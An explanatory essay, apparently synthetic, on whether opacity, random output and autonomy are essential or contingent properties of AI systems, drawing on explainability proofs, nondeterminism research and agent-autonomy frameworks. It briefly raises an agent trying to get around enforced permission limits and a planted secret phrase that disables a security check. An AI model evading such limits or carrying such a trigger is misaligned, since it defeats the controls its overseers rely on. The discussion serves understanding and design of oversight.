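# Which properties of current AI systems are design choices and which are essential: opacity, random output and autonomy

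## The three properties and what it means to call one essential

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people otherwise do by thinking, such as answering questions, translating documents or reading X-rays. The best-known AI products of the 2020s use large language models, programs that produce text one small piece at a time. Writers often describe these systems as opaque, random and autonomous, meaning that no one can tell why they give the answers they do, that the same question gets different answers at different times, and that they act without anyone directing them. Sometimes the description covers only particular products, but often it presents the property as belonging to AI as such, which is an essentialist framing.

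Whether that framing is right affects what a ban would do. A property is essential if no system could do the same job without it, so a law that bans the property bans the technology. Contingent properties come from how people build, serve or sell a system, and banning one only requires them to do so differently. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of how the systems work.

### How a language model produces text, and how it becomes an agent

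A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the basic training step. The network reads some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After many repetitions the developer stops training, and the weights usually stay fixed from then on.

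When a user types a prompt, the network combines it with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A formula by the name of softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1, and a setting, the temperature (τ), controls how sharply the formula favours the top scores:

probability of token i = exp(logit of i / τ) ÷ the sum of exp(logit / τ) over all tokens

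In a made-up example, a model with a vocabulary of only three tokens receives the prompt "The capital of Australia is" and assigns the tokens logits of 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | Logit | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| Sydney | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

At temperature 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so Canberra's share is 7.39 ÷ 11.11, or about 67%. Temperature 0.5 doubles every logit before the exponential, so the figures become 54.60, 7.39 and 1, and Canberra's share rises to 54.60 ÷ 62.99, or about 87%. Temperatures above 1 bring the shares closer together.

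The network's computation ends with the logits, and other software then picks a token. Greedy decoding, also known as temperature 0, always takes the highest-scoring token, here Canberra. Sampling draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose range contains it. If the draw is 0.70 at temperature 1, Canberra covers the range up to 0.665 and Sydney the range from there to 0.910, so the software picks Sydney, which is wrong. At temperature 0.5, the same draw falls inside Canberra's range. The software then adds the chosen token to the prompt and runs the whole computation again for the next one.

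Even the draw is less random than it looks. Computers ordinarily generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a chosen value, the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. If the logits are identical and the seed was saved, a sampled text is as repeatable as one produced by greedy decoding.

Jurafsky and Martin justify sampling by the quality of the text it produces. Greedy decoding tends to produce generic, repetitive text, while sampling without any adjustment picks too many unlikely tokens, so the usual compromise is to sample at a temperature somewhat below 1. This is a good reason to sample when writing a story, but a much weaker one when copying a date off an invoice.

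A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes part of an agent when software places it in a loop and gives it tools, such as a search engine or a program that edits files. *Building effective agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes agents as typically just language models that use tools in a loop, based on feedback from their surroundings. In each round, the model writes a request to use a tool, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back into the prompt. The loop ends when the task is finished or when it reaches a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds. Anthropic distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of steps in advance and the model only fills in each one. The same model, with the same weights, can answer questions in a chat window, fill in a step of a workflow, or run as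 an agent for hours.

### Opacity: to whom, and for what purpose

Opacity is a given person's inability to find out why a system produced a given output, so a system can be opaque to one person and not to another. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller 2025) quotes an earlier definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, on which a process is opaque to a knower at a given time if that knower does not then know all of its relevant elements. If a bank's computer turns down a credit card applicant who cannot learn why, though the bank could find out if it wished, Müller calls the opacity "shallow". In "standard" opacity, the bank's own analysts do not know why either. He is not quite consistent about whether they could find out: in one passage the limit holds "even after research", but in another an expert can overcome it. His "deep" opacity, which no expert could ever remove, concerns something different,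 namely what future methods might extract from a body of data.

Jenna Burrell's 2016 account of where opacity comes from, the most widely used, names three sources: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical expertise among the people affected, and the way algorithms operate at the scale at which people apply them, which is the technical complexity most people mean by a "black box". The legal scholar Cofone uses nearly the same division in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* and attaches a remedy to each source. His essay was prompted in part by an American insurer's long resistance to disclosing how its care-prediction tool, nH Predict, worked. For secrecy, he wants someone to test whether the excuse for withholding information holds up; for a lack of expertise, he recommends an expert; and for complexity, he recommends whatever partial disclosure remains possible, such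 as error rates and a description of the training data. Cofone grants that engineers often cannot say exactly why one input led to one output. Given that concession, his title overstates the case for large neural networks, but it seems right about the things a patient or a regulator most often wants to know.

Facchini and Termine's *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* describes a different view of opacity, the "received view" among scholars of explainable AI, who mostly adopt it without stating it. On this view, opacity is intrinsic to machine-learning systems because of their inner complexity, so a neural network is opaque no matter who examines it. These scholars regard decision trees, rule-based systems and linear models as transparent by nature.

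Facchini and Termine give two cases against this view. Neuroscientists who study human vision regard deep neural networks as more transparent than rule-based models, because a network shows how an architecture somewhat like the brain could carry out vision. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations lead to a disease may find a decision tree and a neural network equally opaque, because neither explains the mechanism. Since the ranking of systems changes with the question, Facchini and Termine classify opacity by what the person is missing. In access opacity, the person cannot get at the relevant parts of the system, because its designers hide them, the person lacks the background, or there are too many parts to survey. In link opacity, the system predicts a phenomenon well but conveys too little about the phenomenon's causes, mechanisms or laws. The third type, semantic opacity,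 concerns meaning. They also point out that a system can be described at several levels, from the functions it computes down to the electrical events in the hardware, and that a person needs access only to the levels that suit the purpose.

This correction is sound, but a property can be relative to a person and still be unavoidable. Whether a stone is too heavy to lift depends on who is lifting, and some stones are too heavy for everybody. Defenders of intrinsic opacity can accept that opacity is relative and still hold that every human being is equally badly placed to answer the question "why this output?" *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues roughly this. It separates opacity in practice, where only the system's size keeps a competent person from understanding it, from opacity in principle, where no user or developer is in a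 position to understand it, and holds that virtually all systems trained on large data sets have both. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) locates the difficulty in a network's training rather than in the finished network. Researchers can have full access to the learning procedure and still not understand how it arrived at what it learned, so missing access cannot be the whole explanation. Both arguments concern large neural networks, and neither, as it stands, covers every system that might do the same job.

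### Three different things called random

When people say that AI output is random, they may mean sampling, numerical variation or unpredictability. These have different causes, and removing one does not remove the others.

Sampling is the draw from the list of probabilities. The software does it on purpose, and greedy decoding or a fixed seed removes it.

Numerical variation comes from rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited count of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering essay from an AI company, gives an extreme case. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but if it does the subtraction first, it returns 0.1. A server that runs a language model handles many users' requests together in a batch,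 and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. A user's logits may therefore shift in their last digits depending on how many other requests the server is handling. This usually doesn't affect the output, but if two tokens are almost tied, even greedy decoding can flip from one to the other, and the texts then differ from that token on. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports significant differences in responses after changes in batch size or in the number and version of the graphics processors (GPUs). The effect was especially marked in models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, where a small early difference can grow.

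Thinking Machines says that whether such a server is random depends on who is observing it. Given exactly the same requests from all users, the server returns exactly the same outputs, so its operator can fairly call it deterministic. An individual user can't control or see the other requests, so to that user the answers vary for no visible reason.

A system is unpredictable when people can't foresee what it will do, and this doesn't require chance. A chess program with no random element still surprises its author, whose quickest way to learn its next move is to run it. A language model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt may still respond to a reworded question in a way nobody expected, and it may also repeat the same falsehood every time. "Random" in this sense is closer to opacity than to chance. Changing the temperature setting will do little for someone who asks for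 "less random" AI and wants fewer surprises.

### Autonomy, ability and permission

Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without a person's involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines it as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user, which makes autonomy a design decision. The paper distinguishes autonomy from agency, which concerns how much an agent can change in its environment. For example, a program that processes numbers in the background all day without supervision has high autonomy and little agency. An agent with many powerful tools has more agency, but less autonomy if it asks before using them.

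Being able to do a task is also different from being allowed to do it. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), writing from within the oil company ExxonMobil, compare agents to employees, who may be able to do a task alone but still need a signature first. They rate each agent once for what it can do and once for what the company authorises it to do. The first rating sets an upper limit on the second but does not otherwise determine it. They applied the scheme to a data-engineering agent in use at the company, which rated high on ability but was deliberately given a lower level of permitted autonomy. They criticise many older scales for combining ability and permission in a single ranking. On such a scale, a more capable system automatically ranks as more autonomous, so a reader who accepts the ranking also accepts the assumption that autonomy is an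 essential property of capable systems.

The autonomy a machine is permitted also depends on where it is used, even when its abilities stay the same. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, observes that being able to run a warehouse by itself does not entitle a machine to the same level of autonomy in a care home. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes low autonomy as often an intentional choice in high-stakes work, where it keeps checkpoints and human decisions in place, so it is not necessarily a sign of immature technology.

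Permissions restrict an AI agent only to the extent that something enforces them. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that could technically compose a valid order to a stockbroker although its permissions forbid placing one. Instructing the agent that it is "only a researcher" may influence its behaviour, but an enforceable limit requires separate software that refuses the order. All of these works are about how to set limits, and they offer little evidence on how well those limits hold when a very capable agent tries to get around them.

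### Essential properties and four grades of necessity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Essential vs. Accidental Properties* distinguishes two main senses of "essential". In the modal sense, an essential property is one a thing must have, and an accidental property is one it has but could lack. In the other sense, called "whatness" in the entry, an essential property helps answer what the thing is. Disputes about AI nearly always involve the modal sense, since they are about which properties a system could lack.

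A thing may need a property to fit a description without that property being essential to the thing itself. Necessarily, all bachelors are unmarried, but it does not follow that Michael, who is a bachelor, could not have married. Similarly, any system that picks its tokens at random necessarily has an element of chance, but it does not follow that the model inside it could not have run without random sampling.

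The philosopher W. V. Quine raised a related worry. If we describe a man as a mathematician, rationality seems essential to him and having two legs does not, but if we describe the same man as a cyclist, the reverse seems true. Quine's critics reply that things have some properties necessarily, however we describe them. We don't have to settle this dispute for AI, because we are comparing systems that do the same job, and the job supplies the description. But someone has to specify the job, and which properties count as essential depends on how they do it. Writing a different poem each morning requires variation, while applying a given tax rule does not.

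The entry also distinguishes a property that a thing could not have lacked from one it cannot lose. A man who once served as an Athenian soldier can never lose the property of having served, though he might never have served at all. The opacity of a finished neural network may be somewhat similar. Perhaps nobody will ever be able to read its weights, but its builders might have trained a readable system to do the same work.

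"Possible" also has several meanings. Someone who says that Socrates possibly visited Sparta means only that they don't know that he didn't. Likewise, "nobody knows how to build a transparent system for this" is a claim about what people know, not about whether such a system could exist, though it may be excellent evidence about the next few years.

With these slips out of the way, claims that AI must have a certain property fall into four grades.

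Some claims that a property is essential are true by definition. For example, "an agent takes actions" is true because of what the word "agent" means. Nobody can refute such a claim, but an engineer or a legislator learns very little from it.

Other essential properties can be proved for any system that does the task, because they follow from the task rather than from the system's name. Sorting is a standard example. Any method that sorts n items only by comparing them in pairs needs, in the worst case, a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as n log n.

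A property is avoidable with a trade-off if a system could do the job without it but would give up something else, such as speed, accuracy or staff time. Numerical variation is plausibly one example. Engineers can make the hardware add numbers in the same order however many requests arrive, but according to Thinking Machines, the simplest way to do this leaves some processor cores idle when there are few requests.

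The last category is accidents of present engineering, which the system's job gives no reason for and which would take almost no effort to remove. An example is a chat program that gives users no way to set the random seed.

A property is essential if the claim about it falls in the first two grades, and contingent if it falls in the other two. The boundary between a price and an accident is blurred because it depends on what counts as cheap and for whom. The boundary between a proof and a price is sharp, but people miss it most often, because a property that no company will pay to remove looks from outside just like one that cannot be removed, even though the price can fall.

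### Which part of the system has the property

"AI" can refer to several layers of technology, and a property may enter at any of them. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, kept 37 for their definitions, and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents by hand. They found that the definitions in documents from governments and other organisations were often ambiguous and inconsistent, particularly about where the model ends and the system begins. For present-day neural networks, they propose that the model consists of the trained weights and the architecture that uses them. The system adds an interface and the configuration that connects everything. Under that definition, the temperature setting and the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation are outside the model, and an agent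 is always a system.

It helps to divide what lies outside the model into the software that runs it, the product a customer sees and the institution that deploys it.

| | Model | Serving software | Product | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Weights without readable meaning | No stored record of the computation | A verdict on the screen without reasons | Refusal to disclose error rates |
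| Random output | Probability spread over several tokens | The draw; sums whose order varies with load | No control over temperature or seed | No policy of recording the settings in use |
| Autonomy | Ability to plan and to write tool requests | The loop that carries the requests out | Presence or absence of an approval step | Accounts and access rights granted |

As the middle row shows, the randomness in a language model's output comes mostly from outside the model. Apart from rounding, a model returns the same probabilities every time it gets the same input, and a list of probabilities is not itself random.

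Courts have already had to decide which layer was at fault. Sun and colleagues discuss a Chinese case in which the court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a companion application, of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with the developers rather than the underlying model, reasoning that components they had added drew out the behaviour.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

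Only a proof can establish that a property is essential, and only under the proof's premises. The sorting theorem, for example, covers methods that compare items in pairs, so a method that sorts numbers into piles by their digits can beat the theorem's limit. Likewise, an impossibility proof about AI applies to a system somebody wants to build only if its premises describe that system. The same is true of an informal argument, but its premises may be hard to find.

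One working counterexample, a system that does the job without the supposedly unavoidable property, is enough to refute a claim of necessity. People then usually dispute whether it really does the same job. For example, a readable scoring rule that matches a neural network on loan applications shows that opacity isn't necessary for that task, but it doesn't settle whether opacity is necessary for writing essays. A counterexample is still valid if it is slow or took a team of specialists a year to build. The lack of one doesn't prove that a property is essential, though it becomes some evidence once many capable people have tried hard to find one and failed.

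Observing systems in use shows which properties are common, but not which are essential. According to Thinking Machines, nearly all services that offer language models return varying answers even at temperature 0, so anyone buying such a service today should expect variation. It could be this common because it is mathematically unavoidable or because few operators have bothered to remove it.

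## Proofs and arguments that complex AI must be opaque

Two recent papers offer proofs that no explanation of a complex AI system can be both complete and readable. If the proofs cover every system that could do the same job, opacity is essential and engineers cannot remove it. Both papers measure complexity by the length of computer programs.

### Complexity as the length of the shortest program

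The overview *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) describes the Kolmogorov complexity of a text as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has a very low complexity, because one line of code can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because the tosses follow no rule and the program has to contain the whole record. The complexity of a function, meaning anything that turns inputs into outputs, is the length of the shortest program that computes it.

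The measure depends on the choice of programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Nobody can calculate it for an arbitrary text, because there is no general way to rule out a shorter program. Running time doesn't affect the measure, even if the program takes a thousand years to finish.

### The complexity gap theorem

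Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs. An explanation is another function, g, which takes the same inputs, approximates f's outputs and is simple enough for people to follow. Writing K for Kolmogorov complexity, Rao proves the following:

If K(g) < K(f) − c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x.

The constant c depends only on the choice of reference computer. In words, any explanation appreciably simpler than the system must be wrong about it somewhere.

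If g gave the same output as f for every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f. The shortest program for f could then be no longer than that one, so K(f) would be at most K(g). This contradicts the assumption that K(g) is smaller than K(f).

This is correct, but it follows almost immediately from the definition of complexity, even without the constant. People care about how often an explanation is wrong and on which inputs, and the theorem guarantees only that it is wrong on at least one. Suppose a spam filter blocks every message with more than ten links, plus one harmless 1,000-bit message that somebody composed by tossing coins. Any program for this filter has to identify that message, which takes roughly 1,000 bits. "It blocks messages with more than ten links" is a much simpler explanation, and it is wrong about only one of the roughly 10³⁰¹ possible messages of that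 length, which the filter will almost certainly never receive. A single exception can still matter a great deal if someone planted it, for instance as a secret phrase that switches off a security check.

Rao also states a theorem about systems that answer yes or no to every possible input of n bits, where a coin toss has fixed each answer. The full list of answers is 2ⁿ bits long. Rao claims that, almost certainly, any explanation more than about n bits shorter than this list gets at least a quarter of the inputs wrong.

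This claim is false as stated. An explanation could list three-quarters of the answers and use the more common remaining answer for every other input. It would be about a quarter shorter than the full list and wrong on at most an eighth of the inputs. The proof fails when it multiplies the number of possible explanations by the chance that a given one is accurate enough, because that step works only for explanations shorter than about 18% of the list. With 20-bit inputs, the list has 1,048,576 answers, so the repaired theorem covers explanations of up to about 189,000 bits.

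The repaired version is still a strong result, but it applies to systems nobody would build. If coin tosses determine the answers, a model trained on some of them has no pattern to learn and can only guess the rest. Trained models are useful because their tasks have regularities, which a short explanation can also use.

### Explaining one decision instead of the whole system

Explanations can be much simpler if they only have to hold near one input. Rao shows this for functions whose output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. Within a distance r of an input x₀, the output of such a function differs from f(x₀) by at most L × r. If L × r is no larger than the acceptable error δ, the single number f(x₀) is enough to explain the system's behaviour throughout that neighbourhood.

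Suppose a bank's model uses 20 facts about an applicant, each scaled from 0 to 1, to calculate a risk score. Let the slope limit be 2 and the acceptable error 0.05. To explain the whole model, Rao's method divides the space of possible applicants into small cubes and stores one score for each. This accuracy requires 90 cubes along each of the 20 dimensions, or 90²⁰ (about 10³⁹) scores in total. A single score is enough to explain the model for applicants within 0.025 of one particular person.

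According to Rao, a local explanation needs roughly log(L × r ÷ δ) bits, however many inputs there are. The proof supports this only for small neighbourhoods. For larger ones, Rao splits the neighbourhood into many small balls and counts the bits needed to find the right ball, but leaves out the bits needed to store each ball's score.

The enormous global figure is what one method requires, not the minimum possible. Rao gives a lower bound that is supposed to confirm exponential growth with the number of inputs, but solving it for the length of the explanation gives only roughly proportional growth. The bound also can't hold for every function, since a model that gives everyone a score of 0.3 stays within the slope limit and can be explained in one sentence. For the worst functions, growth is exponential. Rao's later result is more encouraging for ordinary functions. If data with 1,000 measurements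 per case vary in only about ten independent ways, the exponent falls from 1,000 to ten.

Under the local result, "Applicants like you score about 0.31" counts as an explanation because it is short and accurate to within 0.05, but it gives a rejected applicant no reason for the decision. In Rao's framework, an explanation is a simpler function that predicts the same outputs, which is not always what people want when they ask for reasons.

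### The four-way conflict

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a more informative result, which they call a quadrilemma. They argue that four conditions cannot all hold together: the right answers in the AI's environment are complex, the AI performs well, people can interpret the explanation of its behaviour, and that explanation is completely faithful. The argument doesn't require a definition of "interpretable", only the premise that an interpretable explanation must at least be short, because people can read and remember only so much.

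The remaining conditions do get exact definitions. For a prompt x with right answer y, C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. Performance is the AI's surprise at the right answer, −log Q(y | x), where Q(y | x) is the probability the AI gave to it. An AI that gave the right answer a probability of one-half has a surprise of 1 bit, and one that gave it 1 in 1,024 has a surprise of 10 bits. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program, the interpreter, can compute from it the probability of every possible answer, as precisely as anyone likes. Writing ℓ for the length of the explanation in bits, the inequality is

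−log Q(y | x) + ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

where c is a constant that does not depend on the AI, the prompt or the answer. In words, the AI's surprise plus the length of the explanation, plus a small correction, must be at least as large as the complexity of the right answer.

This is because a faithful explanation helps to compress the answer. Anyone who has the explanation can compute the AI's probabilities and use them in a standard code that specifies the right answer in about as many bits as the AI's surprisal. The explanation and the code word together make a program that prints the answer, so the program can't be shorter than C(y | x), the length of the shortest such program. The logarithm accounts for the extra bits needed to mark where the explanation ends and the code word begins.

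For example, suppose the right answer has a complexity of 4,000 bits, perhaps a page of English, and ignore c. At 7 bits per character, the shortest explanation the inequality allows is as follows.

| AI's surprise at the right answer | Minimum length of the explanation | In characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | about 3,980 bits | about 570 |
| 1,000 bits | about 2,980 bits | about 425 |
| 3,500 bits | about 480 bits | about 70 |

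A better-performing AI needs a longer explanation, but all of these explanations are short. The 425-character one takes less than half a minute to read at 238 words a minute, the average reading speed that Suzuki and Wang quote.

A program can always print an answer by containing it, so the complexity of an answer is never much more than its length, and neither is the minimum length of the explanation. For a yes-or-no answer, such as a loan decision, this minimum is so small that it rules out almost no explanations. A sentence that only repeats the AI's answer and adds "with probability 1" also counts as completely faithful if the AI always gives that answer, because the definition of faithfulness covers what the AI outputs, not how it produces the output.

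The conflict becomes serious when one explanation has to cover the whole system. We can apply the inequality to a large batch of questions by treating them as a single prompt. Suppose there are a million questions, each answer needs 100 bits that neither the questions nor the other answers supply, and the AI's surprise is 10 bits per answer. The explanation then needs at least 90 million bits, or about eight days of reading without a break. Any system that stores a great many unrelated facts will need a very long explanation for the same reason.

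The constant c is negative, so it loosens the bound, and its size depends on the interpreter. A program that stood in for a human reader would have to be very long, because it would need to contain the background knowledge that the reader brings to an explanation. The inequality therefore rules out less when the reader already knows more.

### Subtracting the noise

Part of the complexity of a right answer is noise. Ten people may write ten good descriptions of the same sunset, and nothing in the request determines which one turns up. Claude Shannon's entropy measures this variation as the average number of bits needed to tell someone which answer came up when they already know the probabilities. *Algorithmic information theory* contrasts entropy with Kolmogorov's measure using a source that can send only two messages. The source's entropy is at most 1 bit, but both messages can be as complex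 as we like by Kolmogorov's measure.

Even a perfect model has an average surprise equal to the entropy, and every other model has more. Noise therefore adds to both sides of Suzuki and Wang's inequality and cancels, so the explanation only has to make up the difference between the average complexity of the answers and their entropy. In the last row of the table, 3,500 of the 4,000 bits might come from free choice among equally good wordings. If so, no model could do better than that row, and the minimum explanation is about 70 characters.

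A thousand fair coin tosses are an extreme case. The outcome is complex, and a model that gives heads and tails equal probability performs as well as any model can. "Each toss is independent and has a one-half chance of heads" is a short and completely faithful explanation of that model. All four conditions therefore hold in the ordinary sense of the words. The inequality still holds only because the unavoidable 1,000 bits of surprise count as poor performance.

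How much can be left after the subtraction? *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives the relevant theorem. For any computable set of probabilities P with entropy H(P), and up to a constant,

H(P) ≤ average complexity of the outcomes ≤ H(P) + K(P).

The remainder is therefore at most K(P), the complexity of the rule that assigns the probabilities. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that entropy and average complexity can therefore differ widely only when the distribution is complex.

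Suzuki and Wang concede that the inequality has no implications for the length of explanations if complexity is replaced by entropy. They reply with a case where the gap between the two can be arbitrarily large, an environment whose only right answer is one long, patternless string. The environment has no noise, so its entropy is zero, while its complexity is the full length of the string. The reply is valid, and it fits the theorem in the lecture notes, because the rule "always answer with this string" is as complex as the string.

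The argument therefore supports only a lower bound, set by the complexity of the task's own rule. That bound is surely large for general conversation, which draws on many languages and a huge number of facts. Suzuki and Wang grant that the conflict would not be a problem if somebody wrote a short program that reproduced the true relation between questions and answers. They doubt this will happen, since no program generated text well before very large models, but they call this a hypothesis that no calculation can confirm.

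### Short is not the same as understandable

Suzuki and Wang claim only that a readable explanation must be short, not that every short explanation is readable. Rao goes further and equates a function's Kolmogorov complexity with the minimal cognitive resources needed to understand it. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Müller mentions, is a good test of Rao's claim. Its developers gave it the aim of winning without telling it which moves were right, and it learned by playing against itself. Anyone with the training code, the random seed and hardware that repeats its arithmetic exactly could regenerate all of its weights, so the finished network has a description far shorter than the weights. That description does not help explain why the program played a certain move.

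Perfect play in Go also has a short description: search every possible continuation and choose the best. The search would never finish in practice, but Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on running time. The right move in any position therefore has very low complexity, and Suzuki and Wang's inequality puts no real limit on explanations of Go programs. Yet a Go network is just as hard to read as other networks of its size. These proofs do not measure what makes it opaque, which is probably the amount of computation between the short description and the move. Suzuki and Wang leave time limits to future work, and they observe that today's large models reuse the same weights many times in a single computation.

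Describing a model by how it was trained saves less space for a language model, because the description has to include the training text, which may well be longer than the weights. But the number of weights gives only an upper limit on the model's complexity.

The opposite objection is that a long explanation may be easy to understand. Suzuki and Wang consider the example of the string "01" repeated a million times. They reply that a regular explanation like this always has a short equivalent, in this case a one-line program, so a proof that rules out short explanations also rules out long regular ones.

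The reply works for regular explanations, but many long documents are irregular and still usable. No short program prints an encyclopedia, and few people could memorise one, but a reader who wants to know when a battle took place can look up one entry. A long document is usable if a reader can find the relevant part and understand it without the rest. Suzuki and Wang point out that the code and weights of a published model are already a complete and faithful explanation of it, but the weights are a list of numbers with no index, so a reader can't use them this way. Reading them all would take too long. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 56 billion bits, and by Suzuki and Wang's figures a person reading day and night gets through about 4 billion bits a year, so the weights would take about 14 years to read.

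### A fact about tasks, and about all software

Neither proof mentions neural networks, training or weights. Rao counts any function from inputs to outputs as an AI system. Suzuki and Wang deliberately define one as broadly as possible, as any computable relation between inputs and outputs that suits the task, including relations with no random element. Both definitions cover a tax program that civil servants wrote by hand.

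Suppose the tax code has so many exceptions that no program shorter than 10 million bits applies it correctly. Then every shorter guide to the program is wrong about some taxpayer. This is unsurprising, and it doesn't make the program opaque. When a taxpayer asks why she owes a certain amount, a programmer can trace the calculation and point to the rule. Old programs sometimes baffle the people who maintain them, but usually because nobody documented them. If a neural network learned to apply the same tax code perfectly, the theorems would place the same limit on it, but tracing its calculation would be far less useful.

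The proofs show that no system that does a complex job can have a complete substitute much simpler than the job. This property is essential, and an office full of clerks would have it too. The tax program also has it but isn't opaque, since a programmer can still find out why it produced a given output. Both papers draw advice for regulators from their theorems, but the advice is sound only where a rule requires a short explanation that is right about every possible case.

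Suzuki and Wang note that the same mathematics also limits explanations of a network's internal states if we count those states as part of its output. The bound can then constrain explanations even of yes-or-no decisions, because the internal states can be long and complex when the answer is short. But this version of the conflict concerns a contingent property, because the bound now depends on the particular network. Another network could do the same job with simpler internal states, or with states that people can read, which is the aim of interpretable-by-design models such as Steerling-8B.

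Müller's case for "deep" opacity is similarly broad, since it rests on what a dataset might one day reveal, perhaps in combination with other data. People have released databases they considered anonymous, and others later found ways to identify the individuals in them. This is a serious privacy problem, but it would also arise with paper files. Müller also describes a partial solution, differential privacy, in which the owner of a database adds calibrated noise to its answers. The noise sets a limit, known in advance, on what anyone can learn about one person from those answers, even with methods invented later.

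### Which features of a network make it opaque

Philosophers have also looked for the source of opacity in the networks themselves. In one argument, a network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does, and training-opaque if they cannot say how the training data led to its weights. The argument also covers five features that writers have blamed for opacity. Each one is added separately to a small model that everyone finds transparent, to see whether the model becomes opaque.

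| Feature | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many weights | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Calculation with sliding values and not symbols | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Outputs that don't change in proportion to inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Internal quantities with no assigned meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Training on small batches in random order | No | Yes, unless every order gives the same result |

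Three of the features do not by themselves make a model opaque, because small models can have them and still be clear. Simple statistical classifiers calculate with continuous probabilities. A postage rate that jumps at 100 grams is nonlinear but easy to understand. An internal quantity without a meaning of its own is often a combination of inputs, as body mass index combines height and weight.

Size can make a finished model hard to read without making its training opaque. People can follow a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions, when it has five branches but not when it has a million. The larger tree's training is still transparent, because each number in the tree reflects a simple count over the data. Incrementality has the opposite effect. In a network with only two weights, both may depend on the order in which thousands of examples arrived, which usually nobody has recorded.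 This history doesn't affect how hard the finished network is to read. An identical network could in principle arise by chance from the random numbers developers use as starting values, and it would be just as readable.

Deep networks have all these features at once, and the combination may make them inference-opaque even if no single feature does. But nobody seems to have found a small model that is inference-opaque, however its makers trained it. This supports, but doesn't prove, the hypothesis that size is the only source of inference-opacity. If the hypothesis is right, just replacing continuous values with symbols, or curves with straight lines, won't make a large network transparent.

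Size alone doesn't stop people from finding out why a system produced a particular output. In a balanced decision tree with a million endpoints, it takes only about 20 questions to reach any one of them. Nobody can hold the whole tree in mind, but a rejected applicant can read the 20 questions that led to the rejection. In an ordinary neural network, nearly every weight takes part in every answer, so there is no short path to read. Size does stop people when each output depends on most of the system at once, and whether it does depends on how the system is built as well as on how much information it has to hold.

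## Proofs and arguments that AI output must be random or unreliable

Even when users can't find out why a system gave an answer, they may want the answer to be true and to be the same next time. Randomness and falsehood in language models have separate causes, and the arguments that each is unavoidable have little in common, although people often treat the two as a single fault.

### Randomness as an input

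Anyone who saves the seed can reproduce a sampled text, apart from small rounding differences on busy servers. The seed is therefore an input to a fixed procedure, like the prompt, the weights and the settings.

Suzuki and Wang build the same idea into their formal definition of a random AI system, which consists of two computable functions. One takes the user's input and a string of random numbers and returns the output, and the other determines when the string is long enough. An image generator often uses a fixed quantity of random numbers, while a language model uses more for each token until the text ends. If the system has no random element, the string is empty. On this definition, all the chance is in the string, so fixing the string makes the system repeatable.

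Fixing the random string that a system uses need not lower the quality of its answers. Suppose a system scores 80% on a set of tasks, averaged over all possible strings. At least one string, used every time, must give a score of 80% or more, because the scores can't all be below their average. Randomness is therefore not essential for jobs in which one good answer per input is enough, but the argument doesn't cover other jobs or show which string to use.

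### Where randomness does useful work

A program that learns by trial and error has to try actions that don't yet look best, or it may never discover better ones. Developers often make it choose at random some of the time. The random choices can come from a seeded number generator, and methods with no random element also work, such as giving rarely tried actions a bonus that shrinks with each attempt.

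Someone who asks for ten slogans wants ten different ones. The software can generate them with the seeds 1 to 10, and reuse seed 7 next week if the customer wants the seventh slogan again.

Games are more demanding because an opponent can exploit any pattern. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can guarantee breaking even on average only by playing each move a third of the time, unpredictably. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. The player could have the whole list of moves in advance, as long as the opponent can't foresee them. Seeded numbers are therefore enough if the seed stays secret and the generator is strong. The Mersenne Twister, a common generator that Suzuki and Wang give as their example, is too weak, because anyone who sees 624 consecutive outputs in full can compute all the later ones. Cryptographers have designed generators that nobody knows how to predict in this way.

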